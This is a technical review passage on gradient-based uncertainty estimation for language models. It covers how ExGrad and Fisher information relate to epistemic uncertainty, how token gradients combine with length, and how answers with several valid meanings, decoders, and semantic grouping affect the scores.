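When only one answer is correct, there is a limit on how often a model can be confidently wrong. Tomov and colleagues derive this limit from the model's average loss, because every confident error has a high loss. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of at least 0.9, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.1 and the loss is at least 2.3. If the average loss is 0.1 and 80% of the predictions give some answer a probability of at least 0.9, no more than about 5% of those confident predictions can be wrong. With an average loss of 0.5, the limit rises to 27%. The limit is therefore useful only for a model that already performs well on the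 kind of question being asked, and it does not show which confident answers are wrong.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) looks for these errors by comparing models with each other. The researchers pooled several datasets and grouped the answers by how uncertain a single model appeared to be. Among the answers that seemed most certain, models disagreed more on the wrong ones than on the right ones. Comparison with a second model can therefore reveal some errors that the first model makes confidently. *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues more broadly that most current methods measure how consistent a model's answers are with one another, and so fail to detect answers that are stable but false.

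### Averaging over the labels

Scoring a single answer makes the result depend on which answer the model happens to write. ExGrad avoids this by averaging over all the labels, so it might seem to be a fairer measure. To see what the average contains, suppose first that the true frequencies q are known and use them as the weights. Expanding the squares gives

Σ_y q_y ‖e_y − p‖² = (1 − Σ_y q_y²) + Σ_y (q_y − p_y)²

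The term in brackets measures the spread of the correct answers, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The last sum measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, which is epistemic uncertainty. The total is 0.75 + 0 for the model that has learned the four correct answers, and 0 + 0.75 for the model that splits its probability evenly among four candidates, only one of which is correct.

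Tomov and colleagues split the cross-entropy in the same way, into the entropy of the true distribution plus the KL divergence from it to the model's distribution. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) apply this split to each token a language model writes. The true distribution is unknown, so the epistemic part cannot be computed exactly. They replace the true distribution with that of an imaginary, perfectly prompted version of the same model.

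ExGrad's stand-in for the truth is the model's own prediction. Substituting p for q makes the last sum zero and leaves an expected squared gradient of

(1 − Σ_y p_y²) ‖h‖²

The substitution thus removes the part that measures a lack of knowledge. Igoe and colleagues describe the remaining factor as a sum of variances, one for each label. This sum is 0.75 for both four-answer models and 0.18 for the confident error, for which the average weighted by the truth would be 1.62.

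REGrad's square-root weights have the same problem, because they are also functions of p. In the last layer, any such weighting produces a function of p times a power of the activations' length. Tomov and colleagues' result applies to that function, so only the activations could distinguish knowledge from guessing.

### What Proposition 3.5 establishes

Wang and Ji's upper bound on the effect of noise in the weights is their Proposition 3.5, which does not mention a correct label. For a small random change Δθ to the weights, it states that

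expected KL(p(θ*) ‖ p(θ* + Δθ)) ≤ ExGrad × expected ‖Δθ‖

To prove the inequality, Wang and Ji replace the logarithm of the altered probabilities with its first-order approximation. The divergence then becomes

−Σ_y p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x)ᵀ Δθ

ExGrad comes from bounding this sum by the lengths of its terms, even though the sum is zero by the score identity. The bound holds for small changes, but it does not show that ExGrad rises and falls with the divergence.

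The leading term is the quadratic one. Differentiating the score identity once more shows that the average second derivative of log p is −F, where

F = Σ_y p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x)ᵀ

This is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the model's distribution changes as the weights move. The divergence is therefore

KL(p(θ*) ‖ p(θ* + Δθ)) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

A one-weight model of a coin flip shows how loose the original bound is. The weight is the logit for heads, and the probability of heads is 0.5, so F = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Moving the weight by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.00125, while Wang and Ji's bound is 0.05, or 40 times as large. If the weight moves by only 0.01, the bound is 400 times as large as the divergence, because the divergence shrinks with the square of the change while the bound shrinks only in proportion to it.

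The sum of F's diagonal entries is ExGrad with squared lengths. But F is computed from the model's own probabilities and their derivatives, not from the correct answers. One coin model may have learned from a million flips of a fair coin and another from none. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 and have F = 0.25, so noise of a fixed size in the weight moves their predictions equally. They differ in how precisely the data determine the weight. A fixed noise level ignores this difference, and only a realistic covariance for the weights could account for it.

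With a single correct label, the two propositions are consistent. As the network becomes certain of the label, F shrinks towards zero, and small changes to the weights barely affect the prediction. (This causes a technical difficulty, because the usual form of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem requires F to be invertible.) But when four answers are equally good and the model correctly gives each a probability of 1/4, the last layer alone contributes 0.75‖h‖² to the sum of F's diagonal, however much data the model was trained on.

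Comparing real models instead of approximating them with gradients would not be enough to fix this. Tomov and colleagues imagine a group of models, each certain of a different answer. The usual measure of disagreement, the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model, is then as high as it can be. But if all of those answers are equally correct, the group's average prediction matches the true distribution of answers exactly, so its epistemic uncertainty by their definition is zero.

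### Where one label is a reasonable assumption

Most of the pictures in Wang and Ji's tests have one correct label, and similar pictures usually share it. A model that had learned the label would put all its probability on it, so any spread in the probabilities means the model has not fully learned the label.

Tomov and colleagues show that when only one answer is correct, epistemic uncertainty equals the negative log-probability of that answer. If entropy is high, no answer can have a high probability, including the correct one, so epistemic uncertainty must be high. A similar guarantee holds for ExGrad's factor, 1 − Σp². If this factor is 0.75, the squared probabilities sum to 0.25, so no label can have a probability above 0.5. The epistemic uncertainty is then at least 0.69, whichever label is correct.

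The assumption also fails outside language, when an image is ambiguous. Johnson and colleagues use CIFAR-10H, which records how different people labelled the same CIFAR-10 photographs. Suppose half of them call a blurred animal a cat and half call it a dog. The animal was one or the other, but the picture does not show which. A model that matches the human labels gives each a probability of 0.5, so its squared residual is 0.5 whichever label is counted as correct. A model that never learned to tell cats from dogs would have the same residual.

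Johnson and colleagues address this by training the model on two independent labels for each image, giving it one as input while it predicts the other. If the model has already learned how people label the image, the extra label should not improve its prediction.

A coin example shows why training on pairs of answers can reveal epistemic uncertainty. If a coin is known to be fair, one head leaves the probability of heads on the next flip at 0.5. If the coin is equally likely to have a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of heads, one head raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.82. On CIFAR-10H, this approach gave better calibrated estimates of epistemic uncertainty than various existing methods. But because it requires training on pairs of answers, it cannot provide a score for an ordinary model that is already trained.

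### Three reasons for several answers in language

Free text breaks the single-label assumption much more often than photographs do, partly because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Tomov and colleagues give the example of "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" as answers to a question about the capital of France. If a model begins its reply with "Paris" with probability 0.6 and with "The" with probability 0.4, the squared residual for "Paris" at that token is 0.32, even if the model would name Paris as the capital either way.

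*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) argues that uncertainty is especially hard to measure in free text because different sentences can mean the same thing. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that token probabilities mix variation in wording with real uncertainty about the answer. Merging paraphrases before scoring can remove the spread caused by wording.

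Other questions have several correct answers with different meanings, so merging paraphrases does not combine them. Tomov and colleagues contrast two medical questions. The question of which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks has one answer, insulin, but a question about medication for type 2 diabetes has several plausible answers, including metformin and sulfonylureas.

For some factual questions, Tomov and colleagues estimate the true distribution by counting how often the relevant facts occur together in a body of text. When the question asks for one component of the fire triangle, the estimates are 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that matched these estimates would have a squared residual of 0.62 for "fuel" and 0.76 for "oxygen". The gap is wider when the question asks for a princess in *Frozen*, where the estimates are 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna.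 The squared residual would be 0.22 for "Elsa" and 0.90 for "Anna", so "Anna" would look about four times as uncertain although both answers are equally correct.

Whether a model should match such frequencies is debatable. A model that always answered "fuel" would never be wrong about the fire triangle, and its gradient in the last layer would be close to zero. But its epistemic uncertainty would be very high by Tomov and colleagues' definition, because it gives almost no probability to heat or oxygen. The low gradient score is more useful to someone who only wants to know whether an answer is correct. The problem with several correct answers therefore arises only if the model spreads its probability among them.

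Models seem to spread probability across the valid answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which the probability of the top answer fell as the number of valid answers grew, while their combined probability stayed about the same. If N valid answers share the probability equally, the negative log-probability of each is log N, which keeps growing with N, while the squared residual, 1 − 1/N, levels off. The squared residual rises from 0 to 0.75 as N goes from one to four, but only by another 0.225 as N goes from four to forty. The first few alternatives therefore cause most of the increase in a gradient score.

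A question can also have several readings. "Who won the World Cup?" leaves out the sport and the year, and each combination has its own correct answer. A model would have to ask which one the user meant, because more training data would not reveal it. *Why Don't You Know?* therefore treats ambiguous questions separately from questions with several valid answers, where no clarification is needed because any of the answers will do.

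To compare these cases, the researchers built 539 sets of three related questions. They used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to rewrite questions with several known answers, and people checked and corrected the results. In each set, one question has a single answer, one asks for any of several answers (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacks the context needed to answer it. The questions in a set share a subject, and the models' replies were similar in length, so differences in the scores should come mainly from the type of question.

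One study tested 16 uncertainty methods on five language models and measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking of the answers and 1 for a perfect one. None of the methods used gradients, but some used the same output probabilities that determine the residual. Averaged over the models, the ratio for the probability of the whole answer fell from 0.580 on single-answer questions to 0.417 on questions with several answers. The ratio fell most, from 0.611 to 0.262, for the method that asks the model to state its own confidence. But seven of the 16 methods did slightly better on questions with several answers when used with Qwen-2.5-14b, and four did with Llama-3.1-8b.

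Ambiguous questions also reduced performance, but for a different reason. When single-answer and ambiguous questions were mixed, the ratio for the probability of the whole answer was 0.438. The models almost never asked for clarification and usually picked one reading and answered it confidently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. A gradient score would probably have the same weakness. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the answer for one reading and 0.1 to the answer for another, the squared residual is 0.02, the same as for a confident error.

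## Combining the gradients of many tokens into one score

A classifier has one output residual per input, but a language model has one for every token it writes. Scoring an answer of T tokens therefore requires combining T gradients into one number. The common ways of doing this can give very different scores to answers that differ only in length.

### Token terms and cross-terms

Because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so is its gradient G:

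G = Σ_t g_t, where g_t = ∇ log p(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)

The squared length of this sum is

‖G‖² = Σ_t ‖g_t‖² + Σ_{t≠s} g_t · g_s

The token terms ‖g_t‖² are never negative. The cross-terms g_t · g_s are positive when two tokens push the weights in similar directions and negative when they push them in opposite directions. An answer of 12 tokens has 12 token terms but 132 cross-terms, so even weak correlations between tokens can change the total a lot.

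Kim (2020), in *Deep Active Learning for Sequence Labeling Based on Diversity and Uncertainty*, computed this sum for the last layer of networks that label every word in a sentence, for example by marking "Boston" as a location. Kim treated the predicted labels as true and used the gradients to choose which sentences people should label next. In the last layer, each cross-term is the product of two dot products, one between the output residuals r = e_y − p and one between the activations:

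g_t · g_s = (r_t · r_s)(h_t · h_s)

### Sampled answers and greedy answers

If the model samples its tokens, the cross-terms average zero. To see why, take a token s and a later token t, and hold the text before t fixed. The gradient g_s is then fixed too, but token t is still random. By the score identity, the average of g_t over the model's own predictions is zero, so the average of g_s · g_t is also zero. This is true for every possible earlier text, and therefore

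average of ‖G‖² = average of Σ_t ‖g_t‖²

The proof requires answers that follow the model's own distribution. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that sampling one token after another meets this condition exactly. The average is over all the answers the model might give to a prompt, so the cross-terms can still be large in any single answer.

When averaged this way, ‖G‖² is ExGrad with squared gradient lengths, applied to whole answers instead of labels. In the last layer it equals the average of Σ_t (1 − Σ_k p_tk²)‖h_t‖², where p_tk is the probability of token k at position t. Like ExGrad for a single label, it distinguishes poorly between knowledge and guessing.

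Greedy decoding removes the guarantee because it always takes the most likely token, so there is no random choice to average over. Suppose a model writes two tokens, assigning probability 0.6 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no" each time. The activation vector is the same both times and has length one. The residual is (0.4, −0.4) for "yes" and (−0.6, 0.6) for "no".

| Answer | Probability when sampling | Dot product of the residuals |
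|---|---|---|
| Two "yes" tokens | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| Two "no" tokens | 0.16 | 0.72 |

The weighted average of the dot products is zero, but greedy decoding always produces "yes" twice. The two token terms then add up to 0.64 and the two cross-terms add another 0.64, so the squared norm is twice the sum of the token terms. With other tokens and activations, the cross-terms of a greedy answer could also be negative.

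Sampling at a temperature other than 1 also breaks the guarantee, though less severely than greedy decoding. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) point out in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that changing the temperature effectively means using a different language model. At a temperature of 0.7, the model in the example would write "yes" with probability 0.641. If the program still computes gradients from the original probabilities, the average residual is (0.041, −0.041) instead of zero, compared with (0.4, −0.4) for greedy decoding.

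The cross-terms also undermine one of Kim's reasons for using the predicted labels, that their gradient norm is a lower bound on the norm for the true labels. The bound holds for a single prediction in the last layer, but it can fail for a sum. If the correct answer in the example is "yes" followed by "no", the two residuals add up to (−0.2, 0.2), and the squared norm is 0.08, far below the 1.28 for the predicted answer.

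### Three ways to combine the tokens

The score can be the norm of the summed gradient, the norm of the mean gradient, or the average of the norms of each token's gradient. How answer length affects the score depends on how the uncertainty is spread over the answer. In the table below, v is the squared gradient norm of an uncertain token, and all other tokens contribute nothing.

| Score | One uncertain token | T equally uncertain, uncorrelated tokens | T identical token gradients |
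|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm of the sum | v | Tv | T²v |
| Squared norm of the mean | v/T² | v/T | v |
| Mean of the squared norms | v/T | v | v |

No method in the table is independent of length in every column. The sum works well if all the uncertainty is in one token, while the mean of the squared norms works well if all the tokens are equally uncertain.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose a model answers "Name a city in France" and gives four cities a probability of 0.25 each, so the squared residual of the token that names the city is 0.75. The model is nearly certain of every other token, with probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and a squared residual of 0.0012. One answer has 3 tokens, and another has 12 because it also says where the city is. We assume that the token gradients are uncorrelated and the activations are equal in size.

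| Score | 3 tokens | 12 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm of the sum | 0.752 | 0.763 |
| Squared norm of the mean | 0.084 | 0.0053 |
| Mean of the squared norms | 0.25 | 0.064 |

The model's uncertainty about the city is the same in both answers. Yet the squared norm of the mean is about 16 times as high for the short answer as for the long one, and the mean of the squared norms is about four times as high. Averaging the norms without squaring them gives 0.31 for the short answer and 0.10 for the long one, a ratio of about three.

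This can reverse a ranking. Suppose another 3-token answer contains one token that the model chose with probability 0.7 over a single alternative. That token's squared residual is only 0.18, but the squared norm of the mean is 0.020, almost four times the score of the 12-token answer with the four-way choice.

Summing avoids this problem here only because the other tokens are so close to certain that it would take 625 of them to add as much to the score as the choice of city. If the other tokens had a probability of 0.9, with one alternative at 0.1, each would have a squared residual of 0.02, and 38 would be enough. A long answer can therefore have a high summed score without containing any real choice.

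Computing the norm of the summed or mean gradient takes one backward pass, but averaging the tokens' gradient norms over the whole network takes one pass per token. Grünefeld and colleagues, who differentiate the mean token probability instead of the log-probability, prefer a single pass partly because it takes less computation. They also argue that the cross-terms carry information about the answer as a whole.

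Grünefeld and colleagues add that their score coincides with an average of per-token norms if the cross-terms are negligible, but this is true only up to a factor of T, the number of tokens in the answer. Without cross-terms, the squared norm of the mean gradient is 1/T times the mean of the squared per-token norms, so the two scores rank answers the same way only if the answers are equally long.

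### Measured effects of length

Most measurements of how gradient norms vary with length come from research on training. *LESS* (2024), a method for choosing training examples, averages the gradient over each example's tokens. The norm of this average was strongly negatively correlated with length across several datasets. When the researchers used the ordinary gradients to select examples for three benchmarks, the selected texts averaged between 11 and 20 tokens, compared with 105 for a random selection. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) found the same negative correlation throughout the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

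*LESS* offers a simple model of the decline, in which each token's gradient is a component shared by the whole text plus independent noise. Averaging over more tokens removes more of the noise, so the norm falls towards the length of the shared component. The researchers doubt that the noise is independent, because the tokens in a text are related in meaning. A shared component would also make the cross-terms positive on average, which the score identity rules out for text the language model samples itself. The simple model therefore suits text from other sources better.

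*In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this decline in small "student" models that learn from text written by larger "teachers". The norm of the student's mean gradient fell roughly in proportion to 1/log T, where T is the number of tokens. At that rate, going from 100 to 400 tokens would lower the norm by 23%. The same increase would halve the norm if the token gradients were uncorrelated and equal in size, and would cut it to a quarter if only one token were uncertain.

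Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that longer texts contain a larger share of unimportant tokens. This dilution alone would probably cause a steeper fall in the gradient norm, so the token gradients may also share a direction, which is possible because the student did not write the text. The researchers multiplied the gradients by log T to compensate, but the unusually short answers of Google's Gemma models still produced very high gradient norms.

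The best evidence for text that a model has sampled itself comes from a reinforcement learning paper, *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025). They drew 128 answers to one mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 1 and summed the gradient over each answer's tokens. The squared distance of an answer's gradient from the average of all 128 grew in proportion to the answer's length. This matches the case of equally uncertain, uncorrelated tokens, in which the squared norm of the sum is Tv. However, they also multiplied each gradient by a factor that depends on the answer's reward. Because that factor depends on the whole answer, the score identity does not guarantee that the cross-terms average zero. Their derivation leaves out the correlations between tokens.

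Scores based on output probabilities have similar biases. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) computed several such scores for Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarisation and mathematics problems. The negative log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over tokens, rose with length. Perplexity and mean token entropy, which average over tokens to correct for length, fell. Translation quality barely changed with length, so the trends there were mostly bias. In mathematics, longer answers were more often wrong, so a useful score should keep the part of the trend that reflects those errors.

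Their remedy is to fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from length, and to subtract the prediction from each score. If quality also varies with length, they fit a second line to quality and use it to restore the part of the trend that reflects quality. This second step requires some answers of known quality. One could correct a gradient norm in the same way. Fitting the line to the logarithms of the norm and the length would probably work better, because length affects the three gradient scores mostly through powers of T.

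A length bias can also make a score look better than it is. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested answer length as an uncertainty score in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Length did about as well as real scores when they marked answers by word overlap with a reference answer, but it came last when another language model marked them. The common overlap measure ROUGE-L gives short answers higher marks, which makes any uncertainty score that rises with length look better.

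### Where the choice between answers is made

In the example with French cities, the model makes its choice at one token. Before the city name, four continuations are equally likely. After "Lyon", the rest of the sentence only has to be consistent with that choice. The same is true within a long name. A model that has written "Alexander Graham" will almost certainly continue with "Bell", whether or not Bell is the correct answer.

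*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) tested an uncertainty score based on the first meaningful token of an answer, skipping punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". The score is the entropy of the 100 most likely tokens at that position. On 1,000 questions from each of two trivia sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, and with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, its average AUROC was 0.820. The usual alternative, which draws ten more answers and counts how many agree in meaning with the greedy one, reached 0.793. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so the two scores performed about equally well, but the first-token score needed roughly one eleventh as much generation.

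Gabriel and Wang also checked whether their score merely reflected length. After controlling for whether the answer was correct, they found almost no correlation between confidence and length on PopQA, but a correlation of about −0.18 remained on TriviaQA for two of the three models.

They did not compute gradients, but the probabilities at that position also determine the output residual there. A gradient score for the first content token alone would be 0.75 for both French answers, whatever their length. Scoring only that token works for short factual answers, but a paragraph can contain many claims, and the first may be correct while a later one is wrong.

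In longer text, the signal seems to lie at the start of each error. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) used answers in which annotators had marked the exact tokens that were false or unsupported. Entropy distinguished the first token of a marked passage from correct text with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens in the same passage. The typical passage had six to eight tokens, so an average over it combines one informative token with five or more that are almost uninformative. Even for first tokens, detectability varied widely from one answer to the next.

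Taking the largest token norm instead of the average would avoid the dilution, but it would introduce a different length bias because a longer answer has more chances to contain one very uncertain token.

### Function words and punctuation

When the model is nearly certain of words such as "of" and "the", they add almost nothing to the sum but increase the token count T, which lowers any average. When the model is unsure about them, they add large terms that have little to do with whether the answer is correct.

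*Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the second effect. A model was asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume and replied "density of an object". The word "density" answers the question, but "of" had very high uncertainty, plausibly because the model could have stopped after "density".

Duan and colleagues tested answers by OPT-13b, an older open model, to questions about short passages. They removed each token from an answer in turn and used a second model to judge how much the meaning changed. Most tokens barely affected the meaning, but together these tokens accounted for most of the summed uncertainty.

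They solve this by weighting each token's negative log-probability by its relevance, with weights that add up to one. The same weights would work for gradients, since a program can apply them to the log-probabilities before differentiating and still needs only one backward pass. If the token for "Lyon" had a weight of 0.9, the squared norm would be about 0.61 for both the 3-token and the 12-token answer. One of the hidden-state methods weights tokens by their entropy instead.

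Weighting single tokens by relevance gave only a small measured improvement over the plain sum. Across four models and two datasets, the average AUROC was 0.678 with relevance weights, 0.675 for the plain sum and 0.644 for the sum divided by length. Duan and colleagues marked answers with ROUGE-L, which may have favoured the plain sum because both penalise long answers, so the improvement could be larger with a fairer marking method.

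Discarding function words and punctuation would be risky. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled answers from individual tokens onwards to find where the final outcome changed. Across seven tasks, they found many such "forking tokens", some of which were punctuation marks. A comma in place of a full stop, for example, lets a sentence go on to qualify its claim, so a token with little meaning of its own can still determine the answer.

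### The decoder chooses the target

In training, the target text comes from a dataset. At test time, the model generates it, so the gradient depends on the decoding method. In the earlier example, a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Greedy decoding always produces the likelier answer, which has a squared residual of 0.02. Sampling produces the other answer one time in ten, and its squared residual is 81 times as high, although the model and the question are the same. Averaging over many samples would give a more stable score, but it requires a gradient for each distinct answer.

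Panigrahi and colleagues found a related effect in real models. When they sampled the teachers' text at a higher temperature, the student's gradient norms increased, even though the student started from the same weights each time.

*Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) compared up to nine deterministic decoders. With Llama2-7B-Chat on TriviaQA, the average negative log-probability was 8.4 for greedy decoding and 25.0 for beam search, which keeps several partial answers and looks for the most probable complete one. Negative log-probability identified poor answers almost equally well with both decoders, with prediction rejection ratios of 0.63 and 0.64. The ratio fell to 0.16 with contrastive decoding, which favours tokens to which the main model assigns a higher probability than a weaker model does.

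Hashimoto and colleagues did not test gradient scores, and some of their decoders change the probabilities as well as the text. A gradient score can separate these two effects, because the program can take an answer from any decoder and then differentiate the unmodified model's log-probability of that answer.

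## Changing the text that is scored

The scores described so far treat one string, the decoder's output, as the correct answer. A program can instead average over many answers, score a meaning, or score a fixed word that is not an answer.

### Averaging over likely answers

Averaging comes from active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people should label next, because labels are expensive. Settles, Craven and Ray (2007), in *Multiple-Instance Active Learning*, looked for the example that would change a classifier the most. Nobody knows its label in advance, so they computed the gradient for each possible label and averaged the lengths, weighted by the classifier's own probabilities. With two labels, positive and negative, the result is

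EGL = o ‖∇E⁺‖ + (1 − o) ‖∇E⁻‖

where o is the predicted probability of the positive label, and ∇E⁺ and ∇E⁻ are the gradients of the training loss after adding the example with a positive or a negative label. EGL stands for expected gradient length. ExGrad uses the same kind of weighted average on test images.

The gradients added little in these first experiments. After people had labelled 100 segments of photographs chosen by EGL, the classifier's AUROC had risen by 0.095. The gain was 0.068 with randomly chosen segments and 0.092 with segments chosen by 2o(1 − o), a measure that uses only the output probability o. On newsgroup posts, EGL and the simpler measure both gained 0.055. With two labels, 2o(1 − o) is the probability factor in ExGrad's last-layer formula, so the similar results are not surprising.

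Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, extended EGL to programs that label every word in a sentence. A ten-word sentence with five possible labels per word has almost ten million labellings, too many for a gradient each. They therefore kept only the N most probable ones:

EGL ≈ Σ_y p(y | x) ‖∇ log p(y | x)‖, summed over the N most probable y

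This shortcut is even more necessary for a language model, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token answers. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Strubell and Hovy, 2022) describes keeping the top few outputs as a common approach. Settles and Craven also warned that EGL can waste labels on outliers, which would change the model a lot but have little in common with the rest of the data.

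### Expected gradient length in speech recognition

*Active Learning for Speech Recognition* (2016) applied EGL to a neural network that transcribes speech. Huang, Child and colleagues squared the gradient lengths and gave a statistical reason. Labelled examples are most useful if they determine the weights precisely. A convenient way to approximate this is to choose examples for which the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix have the largest sum, and this sum is EGL with squared lengths.

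They trained a first model on 190 hours of transcribed speech and used it to choose clips from another 1,700 hours without transcripts. For each clip, they used beam search to find the 100 most probable transcripts, computed a gradient for each and took the weighted average. They then added the correct transcripts of the chosen clips to the training data, trained the model further and tested it on 156 hours of other speech.

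With 20% of the clips selected, EGL led to 11.09% fewer word errors than random selection. The character error rate was 10.84% for random clips, about 10.2% for two confidence measures based on output probabilities, and 9.59% for EGL, so the confidence measures achieved roughly half of EGL's improvement. With 40% of the clips, the three methods performed almost equally well.

Huang, Child and colleagues conclude that EGL can halve the number of labels, because its results with 20% of the clips were about as good as those with 40% chosen at random. This is slightly generous, as the random 40% had a character error rate of 9.28%.

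EGL ranked the clips very differently from entropy. The clips that scored high on EGL but low on entropy were short recordings of silence, background noise or filler words. The researchers could not tell whether these were useful training examples or the kind of outliers Settles and Craven had warned about.

All of this work used EGL to choose training data, not to flag wrong answers, and a score that works for one task may not work for the other. A model can learn a lot from a clip it already transcribes correctly. A clip that the model transcribes confidently but wrongly would be a very useful training example, but EGL gives it a low score because the correct transcript has a small weight in the average.

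Averaging over a language model's answers removes the dependence on the decoder. If the program samples the answers at temperature 1, it can take a plain average of their squared gradient lengths, because likely answers already appear more often. Weighting the samples by probability would count the probabilities twice.

However, averaging does not help when a question has several correct answers, because each candidate is still treated in turn as the only correct one. Like ExGrad, EGL can be just as high for a model that knows several correct answers as for one that is guessing.

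### Grouping answers by meaning

*Semantic Uncertainty* introduced semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty over meanings instead of strings. The program samples several answers and groups two together if each implies the other. A smaller language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, checks both directions. Its input includes the question with each answer, because "Paris" alone implies nothing about France's capital.

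The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of its strings s, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums:

P(c) = Σ_{s in c} p(s)

semantic entropy = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c)

For example, a model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy of the three strings is 0.94. The first two answers mean the same thing, so grouping them gives that meaning a probability of 0.9 and a semantic entropy of 0.33 over the two meanings. If the second answer had been "Rome", the entropy would have stayed at 0.94.

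The researchers labelled 300 answers by hand to check the grouping, which was correct 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. Grouping ten sampled answers can require up to 45 comparisons, but the program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, and the entailment model is small.

In the main tests, OPT-30b gave ten answers to each question. On TriviaQA, these had 1.89 different meanings on average when the model answered correctly and 3.89 when it did not. The number of meanings alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79, while semantic entropy reached 0.83.

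These results depend on questions that mostly have one correct answer. If a model knows four French cities and names each equally often, its semantic entropy is log 4, or 1.39, the same as if it were guessing among four candidates for a single correct answer. Mutual entailment can also separate answers that agree. A strict check would put "Lyon" and "Lyon, in eastern France" in different groups, because the second implies the first but not vice versa.

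Semantic entropy also misses confident errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that if five sampled answers all have the same wrong meaning, their semantic entropy is zero. In some datasets, the answer was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all the samples agreed.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but the values overlapped so much that the AUROC was only 0.58. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations reached AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92, but they learned from labelled examples, which semantic entropy does not use.

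### The gradient of a meaning

Semantic entropy uses no gradients, but a program can also differentiate the log-probability of a meaning. The derivative of a logarithm gives

∇ log P(c) = Σ_{s in c} ∇p(s) / P(c) = Σ_{s in c} [p(s) / P(c)] ∇ log p(s)

The gradient of a meaning is therefore the average of its strings' gradients, each weighted by that string's share of the meaning's probability.

Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) used this identity in *From Language to Programs* to train a model that turns English instructions into short computer programs. Their training data recorded only the result each program should produce, such as a figure moving to the right place. Many different programs could produce the same result, so they increased the log-probability of the whole set of successful programs. The same algebra holds for any set of strings, including answers with the same meaning,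 although they did not apply it to those.

Suppose a model gives four complete answers a probability of 0.25 each, and each answer is one label in a single softmax. If all four are paraphrases, their weights are also 0.25, so the weighted average of the one-hot vectors equals p and the residual is zero. This is the score identity again. A meaning that has all the probability has a zero gradient even if some wordings are more likely than others, because its log-probability cannot rise further.

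Now suppose the four strings express two different correct answers, with two paraphrases each. The weights for the chosen meaning are 0.5 and 0.5, so the residual is

(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) − (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) = (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25)

and its squared length is 0.25. The model knows both answers and has nothing left to learn, yet the gradient is not zero.

| Four strings with probability 0.25 each | Squared residual of one string | Squared residual of its meaning |
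|---|---|---|
| One correct answer, four wordings | 0.75 | 0 |
| Two correct answers, two wordings each | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One correct and one wrong answer, two wordings each | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Four correct answers, one wording each | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Grouping by meaning solves the problem of paraphrase but not that of distinct correct answers. The second and third rows have the same score, although the model is always right in one and wrong half the time in the other.

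The scores also depend on the number of wordings. For K equally likely meanings with m equally likely wordings each, the squared residual is

(1 − 1/K) / m

With two meanings, it is 0.5 if each has one wording, 0.25 if each has two and 0.05 if each has ten, even though the model is equally uncertain between the two meanings in all three cases. A question whose answers allow many wordings would therefore look safer than one whose answers are single names. Computing a residual directly from the meaning probabilities P(c) would avoid this, but the residual would no longer be a gradient with respect to the weights and would contain no more information than those probabilities.

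A program also has to find the strings. If it finds only two of four equally likely paraphrases, it gives each a weight of 0.5 and gets a squared residual of 0.25, as if there were a second meaning. Averaging the gradients of sampled answers doesn't require a complete list, but it introduces noise. With ten samples from the same four paraphrases, the squared length of the average residual would be about 0.075 instead of zero. More samples would reduce it but require generating more answers and computing more gradients.

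Errors in grouping can have the opposite effect. If the entailment model wrongly merges "Paris" and "Rome", the combined group has a higher probability and a shorter gradient, so a real disagreement doesn't show up in the score. A rare string has less effect. Guu and colleagues observe that a program 100 times as probable as another receives about 99% of the weight, and the same would be true of two wordings.

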